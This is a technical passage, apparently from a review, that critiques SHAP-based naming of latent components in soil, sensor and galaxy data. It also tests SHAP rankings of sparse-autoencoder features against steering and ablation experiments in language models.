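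All three encoders return the same component for every real sample. They differ only on inputs whose log-ratios do not sum to zero, which interventional SHAP creates when it combines values from different samples. No such constraint links the latent components, so the decoder scores avoid this problem.

Sipilä and colleagues included the encoder's other input, the map square, when they calculated the scores, but the shares of the 18 elements in their table add up to one without it. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of a component comes from location.

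### Encoder scores for factory sensors

Ghahramani and Zhou scored only the encoder in *CLAIRE*. In their semiconductor factory data, a sensor called Feature 13 is among the most influential inputs in all four latent dimensions they plot, and it has the highest average influence over all 64 dimensions.

An engineer could reasonably start by checking that sensor. But the result does little to distinguish the dimensions, because the same sensor is prominent in all four. The paper also uses a software setting that fills in unknown sensor values as if they were independent of the known ones, although it describes industrial sensor data as redundant.

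Ghahramani and Zhou then look for the "true root causes" of faults by comparing SHAP values between failed and successful products. Features 13, 24 and 12 have consistently high values for failures, which makes them candidates for investigation, but a sensor that only registers the consequences of a fault could show the same pattern. The paper's labels are also inconsistent, because it codes success as 1 when it describes the data but failure as 1 when it analyses the causes.

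The dataset identifies its sensors only by number, so nobody can tell from it what Feature 13 measures. Ghahramani and Zhou acknowledge that experts who know the sensors and the process would have to connect these patterns with known faults.

### How a plausible name can mislead

The decoder scores are mean absolute SHAP values, so they do not show whether IC1 raises or lowers iron or vanadium. Calling IC1 the "iron and vanadium component" because of these scores could mislead readers, since the name suggests soils that are rich in both.

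In the soil data, the log-ratios in each sample add up to zero, so by the linearity axiom IC1's SHAP values for the 18 elements do too. If IC1 raises iron in a sample, it must therefore lower at least one other element. A geologist might interpret a contrast between iron and silicon differently from one between iron and calcium. The sign of the whole component is also arbitrary, so a second training run could return IC1 with high and low values reversed.

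When components interact, a component may not affect the output in a single direction. If humidity equals z₁z₂, raising z₁ increases humidity when z₂ is positive and reduces it when z₂ is negative. Although z₁ gets half the credit for humidity, a name such as "humid conditions" would be wrong for it half the time.

Feature 13's SHAP values are mostly positive when Feature 26 is high, and neutral or negative when Feature 26 is low. Shapley residuals, which measure what the Shapley values fail to capture, can help detect this kind of dependence. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), the residuals reflect interactions when the SHAP values are interventional.

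One component can also combine several causes, either because training has rotated the components or because the causes vary together. In *Extracting an Informative Latent Representation of High-Dimensional Galaxy Spectra*, Iwasaki, Cooray and Takeuchi (2023) used a VAE to compress the spectra of about 320,000 galaxies into four latent variables. The first, D₁, is most strongly related to a galaxy's stellar mass, but it is also related to the galaxy's rate of star formation per unit of mass and its content of heavy elements. Labelling D₁ "mass" is defensible, but it leaves out the other two relationships.

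The four variables are the principal components of the VAE's original latent variables. D₁ and D₂ explain 34% and 32% of the latent variance. When two components have such similar variances, principal component analysis does not determine their directions well, so a slightly different sample of galaxies could produce a different mixture of the two. However, Iwasaki and colleagues report that D₁ remained associated with mass and D₂ with star formation when they changed the number of latent variables.

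A component that affects many variables may just follow a trend they share. The leading weather component in Veneto contributes heavily to temperature and evapotranspiration, which both follow the seasons. The first soil component increases from north to south, but so does average temperature. Two smooth maps can correlate strongly by chance, so a shared gradient is weak evidence for any particular cause.

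### Interpreting the sign of a SHAP value

Keeping the signs solves only part of the problem. A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the input would raise the output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this with a single input that has mean zero and variance one:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the SHAP value there is +2. But the function has its maximum at x = 1, so raising x would lower the output. Even in a linear function, an input with a negative coefficient has a positive SHAP value whenever the input is below its mean.

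Iwasaki and colleagues mistakenly write that a positive SHAP value means that increasing the feature increases the prediction. They use SHAP values from a single galaxy to help interpret D₃ and D₄. For D₄, the values rise at two oxygen emission lines and fall at a hydrogen line. They conclude that D₄ represents the strength of the hydrogen line relative to the oxygen lines, but by their reading of the signs, stronger oxygen lines would increase D₄. When they vary D₄ in the decoder, the oxygen and hydrogen lines become stronger together.

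The encoder and decoder results could both be correct, since they describe different functions. But one galaxy is not enough to establish the direction of either relationship. Plotting the SHAP values against line strength for many galaxies would be more informative.

### How people read SHAP plots

Data scientists often misread these scores even when the inputs have familiar names. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists an income model, a dataset with planted errors and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

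For one planted error, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. Only four participants noticed. One SHAP user checked the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!"

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, 97 of whom saw SHAP plots. Across both tools, only 1.9% accurately explained what the score on the overall importance plot meant, and 48% did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the data's labels. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did.

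Some participants saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants but rated it just as ready for use. One person who saw scrambled SHAP plots put together a story about a married, college-educated, full-time worker and decided that the high income "makes actual sense".

This suggests a risk in naming latent components. If people can explain a scrambled list of familiar inputs, they can probably also come up with an explanation for almost any list of chemical elements. However, the study did not test latent components, and participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

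Researchers can make similar mistakes. Ghahramani and Zhou write that red points in their SHAP plots mark positive values and blue points negative ones. In the standard version of this plot, a point's horizontal position shows the sign, and its colour shows whether the sensor reading was high or low.

More recent studies also find mixed reactions. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under European data protection law. One participant found that SHAP helped them understand the model, while two thought it could mislead. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) tested written explanations tailored to the context on only seven people. Laypeople benefited most, while domain experts could interpret the SHAP output directly and gained little from the tailoring.

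*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of presenting explanations, including two kinds of SHAP plot, while keeping the order and size of the contributions the same. It reports that greater understanding went with lower trust. Lower trust was appropriate because the models were biased. A reader who feels comfortable with a plot has not necessarily understood it.

### The dispute over Shapley explanations

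Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to explaining models, and they criticize both common value functions. With the conditional one, the scores depend on which inputs the analyst includes. For example, suppose f = AB, where A and B are independent and have mean zero. Each gets half of the credit. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, the paper's formulas give A two thirds and B and C one sixth each, although every prediction stays the same.

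They object that the interventional version uses impossible inputs. In their example, a model's third input is defined as the product of the first two, so replacing it alone breaks the definition. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs Kernel SHAP uses, which made the explanations look fair.

A further objection is that Shapley scores do not select causes the way people do. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick the causes that matter to that comparison. Kumar and colleagues give the example of beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. The temperature better explains why a beetle has long wings rather than normal ones, because long wings always require it. A Shapley calculation instead divides the credit among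 the temperature and the mutations. Naming a component also requires choosing a comparison, which the scores do not provide.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that both value functions are useful, the interventional one for explaining a particular model and the conditional one for learning about the process behind the data. They support this with two experiments:

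- **Loans.** They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster.
- **Genes.** They used real gene activity data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a sparse regression model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

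The loan result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in the model's output from setting that feature to its mean. The gene result is more informative, because the conditional ranking could have failed. But the researchers got similar results from interventional SHAP values by using a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

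Chen and colleagues also suggest avoiding the choice between interventional and conditional values by rewriting models in terms of independent factors. A decoder with independent latent components nearly does this. The choice matters more for the encoder because its inputs are correlated measurements. By their reasoning, someone who wants to know which elements contain information about IC1 should use conditional values or an encoder that spreads its weight across correlated elements. The soil study used interventional values, so barium's top rank describes one trained encoder and might change if the encoder were retrained.

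Their reply does not answer all of the criticism. Even with independent components, Shapley values split a product's credit equally, and the analyst has to choose a comparison. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one. It proves that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are in practice.

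### Evidence for a name

A good first step is to plot a component's signed SHAP values for each output against the component's own values. For IC1 and iron, a rising line would mean higher values of IC1 go with more iron relative to the other elements. A curve that changes direction would rule out this simple description. If samples with the same IC1 value have very different SHAP values, IC1 interacts with other components.

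The analyst can also vary one component while holding the others fixed. Iwasaki and colleagues hold the others at zero. An iVAE has no natural zero, so it is better to start from several real samples and vary the component within the range found in similar samples. This keeps the decoder's inputs close to combinations that occur in the data.

Maps and time series show where and when a component is high. They were essential to interpreting the Veneto components, since a row of scores cannot show a seasonal cycle. But they are most convincing when the analyst predicted the pattern before looking at them.

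Comparing components with measurements that the model did not use is a stronger test of their meaning. Iwasaki and colleagues compared their latent variables with eight galaxy properties, using mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships. The evidence is only partly independent, because several of these properties came from a catalogue based on the galaxies' optical light as well as ultraviolet and infrared.

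On a criterion that penalizes extra variables, models that received properties such as stellar mass directly all did worse than the model with four learned variables. D₁ is therefore related to mass, but mass is not a full substitute for it.

Sipilä and colleagues write that interpreting the soil components in depth requires subject expertise and is beyond the scope of their paper. They describe the maps of the two leading components but do not attribute either to a geological process. The published evidence supports describing IC1 as a component with large shares in iron and vanadium that is low in northern Europe and high in the south.

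To call IC1 "weathering", for example, a geochemist would need to predict how it relates to something the model never received, such as clay content, and then check that prediction. An experiment that changed the suspected cause would give stronger evidence, but such experiments are much easier to do inside a language model than on soils across a continent.

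## Testing rankings of language-model features against interventions

Researchers can measure what a latent component does to a language model's output by stopping the computation after one layer, changing the internal values and running the remaining layers. They can then compare this effect with the component's SHAP score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made this comparison for sentiment in film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. The scores correlated weakly with the size of a component's effect and hardly at all with its direction, although the second result is due in large part to how they averaged the scores.

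### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, the model in the film-review experiment, each list has 768 numbers. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so one activation may help represent many unrelated concepts.

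A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, z is the list of features, σ is a function that sets most features to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 32,768 features. Each feature has a column of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a row of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the activations.

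This decoder is linear, so its rows are coefficients of the kind an iVAE decoder lacks. The rows don't show how the later layers of the language model turn the activations into a prediction of the next token, so researchers intervene on features to find out. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the activations. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the feature's decoder row to the activations.

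### SHAP values of a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from its features, and applied SHAP to the probes rather than to GPT-2's later layers. The SHAP values therefore describe how the probe turns the features into a sentiment label, while the interventions measure how the rest of GPT-2 turns them into probabilities for the next token.

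A SHAP ranking can disagree with the results of interventions even if SHAP works perfectly. Suppose two features are always active together in positive reviews, but the language model's later layers use only the second. A probe can predict sentiment equally well from either feature and may happen to use only the first. SHAP then correctly gives the first feature all the credit for the probe's output, although changing that feature would not affect the language model's output.

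### The film-review experiment

The reviews come from SST-2, a collection of single sentences labelled positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed took the activations after layer 7 at the last token of each sentence and converted them into features. Their linear probe, a logistic regression with about 1,400 non-zero weights, classified 76.1% of the validation sentences correctly. They kept the 116 features that had a non-zero weight and were active in at least 5% of those sentences. A small neural network trained on these features classified 73.5% correctly.

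The researchers calculated exact SHAP values for the linear probe and used DeepSHAP for the neural one, with 100 background sentences and 2,000 sentences to explain. They compared SHAP with two other attribution methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the probe's output by the feature's distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients instead multiplies that distance by the average slope along a straight line from the baseline, as PAUSE does for the reconstruction error.

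Finally, they steered each of the 116 features at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful" as the next word. The comparison run also went through the autoencoder, but without steering. The table gives rank correlations between each method's scores and the measured effects.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction |
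|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Size of the probe's weights | −0.011 | – |

After correction for the number of tests, SHAP's correlations with size remained significant for both probes, as did the linear probe weight's correlation with direction. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks, so the feature with the highest SHAP score often won't have the largest effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of the four are the same result, because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are algebraically identical for a linear function.

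They also repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, and none of the 150 individual correlations remained significant after correction. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because 20 features are too few to establish a correlation as small as the linear probe's average correlation with size. That average was 0.264, almost the same as for all 116 features.

The neural result is less robust. When the researchers steered every token instead of only the last, SHAP's correlation with size fell from 0.279 to 0.210 and was no longer significant.

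### Why the averages lost the direction

In this experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values of each feature and removed the sign only when they compared the sizes of the averages. The soil and weather components are instead ranked by mean absolute SHAP value, which removes the sign before averaging.

For a linear probe, a feature's average signed SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the explained sentences and its mean in the background. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the means differ only slightly, by chance, and the sign of the difference is nearly random. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.50 in the background and 0.45 in the explained sentences has an average signed SHAP value of −0.10, even though raising the feature always raises the probe's output.

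This score would therefore have a correlation near zero with direction even if the probe matched the language model perfectly. The probe weights, which lack the random sign, had a correlation of 0.410, so the linear probe did contain information about direction, and the averaging removed it. A similar cancellation probably affects the neural probe, although it is not linear.

The same noise affects the comparison of sizes, so mean absolute SHAP values might have done better without it. But 0.256 may also be too high. The researchers pushed each feature in proportion to its typical activation, and SHAP values also grow with activation. Features with large activations would tend to score high on both measures even if the probe and the language model had nothing else in common. This could be why SHAP did better on size than the raw weights.

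### Values for single sentences

SHAP values for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated, one at a time, the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averages. They then checked which kind of score better predicted the effect.

| Comparison | Linear: sentence | Linear: average | Neural: sentence | Neural: average |
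|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all features | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Size, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

The large advantage of a sentence's own SHAP values in the first row comes mostly from inactive features. Ablating a feature that is already zero changes nothing, and the sentence's own values are small for such features, while averages over many sentences cannot reflect which features are inactive in a particular one. Among active features the advantage disappears, and for the neural probe the averages do considerably better. A ranking over many sentences can thus predict the size of an ablation's effect better than the sentence's own values.

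The individual values still do better than the averages on direction. In the linear case, this is because an active feature is usually above its mean, so its SHAP value has the same sign as its weight. The correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are still low, however. The strongly negative correlations for the averages also deserve some caution, because all 100 sentences share the same set of averages. If the background happened to give an influential feature the wrong sign, the error would recur in every sentence where that feature was active.

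### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Low correlations can mean that the scores are wrong or that the measurement is too crude. To find out which, the researchers tested the measurement on sentences they had edited in known ways. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and appended "it was" plus a sentiment word to others that had none. GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the measurement works but is noisy.

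They then tested whether the SHAP scores could identify the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, and suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. However, the edits also differ in position, because an inserted word comes at the end of the sentence, where the probe takes its features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Deleting words only from the end would show how much position matters.

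### Agreement between attribution methods

For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, far higher than their correlations with the measured effects. This agreement is weak evidence about the language model, because all three methods explain the same probe with the same background data. If the probe relies on a feature that the language model does not use, all three will give that feature a high score. For the linear probe, the three rankings must agree perfectly for algebraic reasons, so their agreement is no evidence about GPT-2.

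In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between attribution methods as a goal. They apply six methods, including a version of SHAP, to a language model that classifies patients by stage of Alzheimer's disease. They then train another network to produce explanations close to a weighted average of the six, and judge the results by how sparse they are and how little they change under small changes to the input. Stable explanations are easier to use in a clinic. However, neither sparsity nor stability shows whether changing a highly ranked feature would change the model's diagnosis, and averaging cannot remove an error that the methods share.

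Disagreement between two rankings is more informative than agreement, since they cannot both be right about the same effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two methods that trace effects through the language model itself. The two methods' scores for the model's components had an average correlation of only 0.36.

### The probe, the autoencoder or the model

The SHAP formula is the least likely cause of the weak correlations with size. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, and integrated gradients, which does not use Shapley values, did as well as SHAP on the neural probe.

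The probe is a more plausible cause, because Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found the same gap in larger models. They first prove that data on activations and outputs generally cannot determine an intervention's effect. Suppose a model has two internal values, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero for every observed prompt. The functions h₁ and h₁ + 5h₂ then fit the data equally well, but raising h₂ by one changes only the second, by 5. Any score calculated only from such data, including a probe's weights, has this limitation.

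They then ablated single features in four models, ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of the cases with a non-zero effect. This is worse than guessing, probably in part because their probe uses only the last token and predicts no change for features that are inactive there. Predictions from the gradient of the language model's output had the right sign in 91–97%.

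Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between the ranking and the effects of ablation but doesn't add evidence for it.

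The age and size of GPT-2 Small are also unlikely to explain why probes failed, because probes failed in the larger models too and gradients worked in GPT-2. Size could still affect how well the "wonderful" and "awful" scores capture sentiment, and noise in those scores would lower every correlation.

The effect of autoencoder error on the results is unknown. The comparison run in the film-review experiment also used reconstructed activations, so the error does not count as part of a feature's effect. But GPT-2's later layers received imperfect input in both runs, which may have changed how they responded. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding back the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Repeating the film-review experiment that way would settle the question with little effort.

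Gradients are also an unreliable substitute for interventions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports the correlation between gradient-based estimates and the effects of real interventions in two models that control robots. It is 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other. *reward-lens* (2026) tests a simpler score in models that rate answers, which measures how much each of 64 components adds directly to the final rating. The score's correlation with the effect of intervening on the component was at most 0.3 in all six comparisons and negative in three. In a helpfulness example, late components made the largest direct contributions, but the largest intervention effects came from early components, which act through later layers.

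### What a feature detects and what it changes

A probe finds features whose activations correlate with sentiment. Those activations depend on the encoder, whereas the effect of steering depends on the feature's decoder row and the model's later layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which influence the tokens the model generates. In two Gemma 2 models, steering with features that had high input scores but low output scores had no meaningful influence on the text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering.

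Liu and Deng work out what a feature does from the weights alone. Multiplying its decoder row by the matrix that converts activations into token scores shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Multiplying its encoder column by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features promote a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "freeze". In Llama-3.1-8B, such features are almost absent from the early layers but make up more than half of the features in the last layer. The early layers have many features that respond to particular input tokens.

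They checked these predictions by ablation. They paired each feature that promoted a coherent group of tokens with another feature from the same layer that had a similar decoder norm and was active at the same position. In 88–100% of the pairs, removing the first feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the second did. These predictions did much better than the probe-based rankings, but the task was easier because the weights show a feature's direct effect on a token that the method itself selected.

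Weights can also reveal roles that a sentiment score would miss. Some features mainly affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one such feature changed the attention pattern it was supposed to control far more than removing a matched feature did. A feature like this could strongly affect how the model processes a review without favouring either "wonderful" or "awful".

### Feature circuits

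Many features usually act together, and a small set of model parts that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task is called a circuit. Li and Subramani built feature circuits for six tasks in Gemma-2-2B. They scored the features on each example and selected the top 10%. Each task's circuit contained the features selected in at least half of the examples. The circuits had 226 features on average.

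The feature circuits are fairly specific to their tasks. A task lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy when its own circuit was removed than when another task's circuit was. Circuits made of whole attention heads and network blocks showed no such difference. But on average, only 17.3% of the features selected for an example belonged to its task's circuit, so the feature circuits leave out most of what happens in a single example.

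In one task, the model reads a sentence with two names and has to continue with the right one. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left its accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000, partly because this removed more than 1,000 features at a time. Still, Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Averaging a ranking over examples would therefore place the template features higher and could miss the ones that select the name.

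### Making the language model the payoff

An analyst can rank features by their effect on the language model without a probe by using the model's output as the payoff of the game. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) come close to doing this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features as players, keep some and remove the others, hold the rest of the activations fixed, and record an output such as the score of the correct name. They run 384 of the 65,536 possible coalitions, fit a regression to 256 of them, and test its predictions on the other 128. The method resembles Kernel SHAP, except that every coalition has the same weight.

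In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, adding up the effects of single features ranked the unseen coalitions with an average correlation of 0.978. Including pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Single-feature scores can therefore describe a language model well when they come from interventions on that model. The choice of features also matters, because single effects explained less of the variation in all 18 combinations of model and task when the researchers replaced the features with random rotations that left the total contribution unchanged.

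The effects of steering are harder to predict. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, spread over many layers, and measured how combinations of them changed the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Ranking the combinations by the effects of single directions gave a correlation of only 0.587, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.779. Anyone steering with several features at once should therefore test the combination, even if each feature has a reliable individual score.
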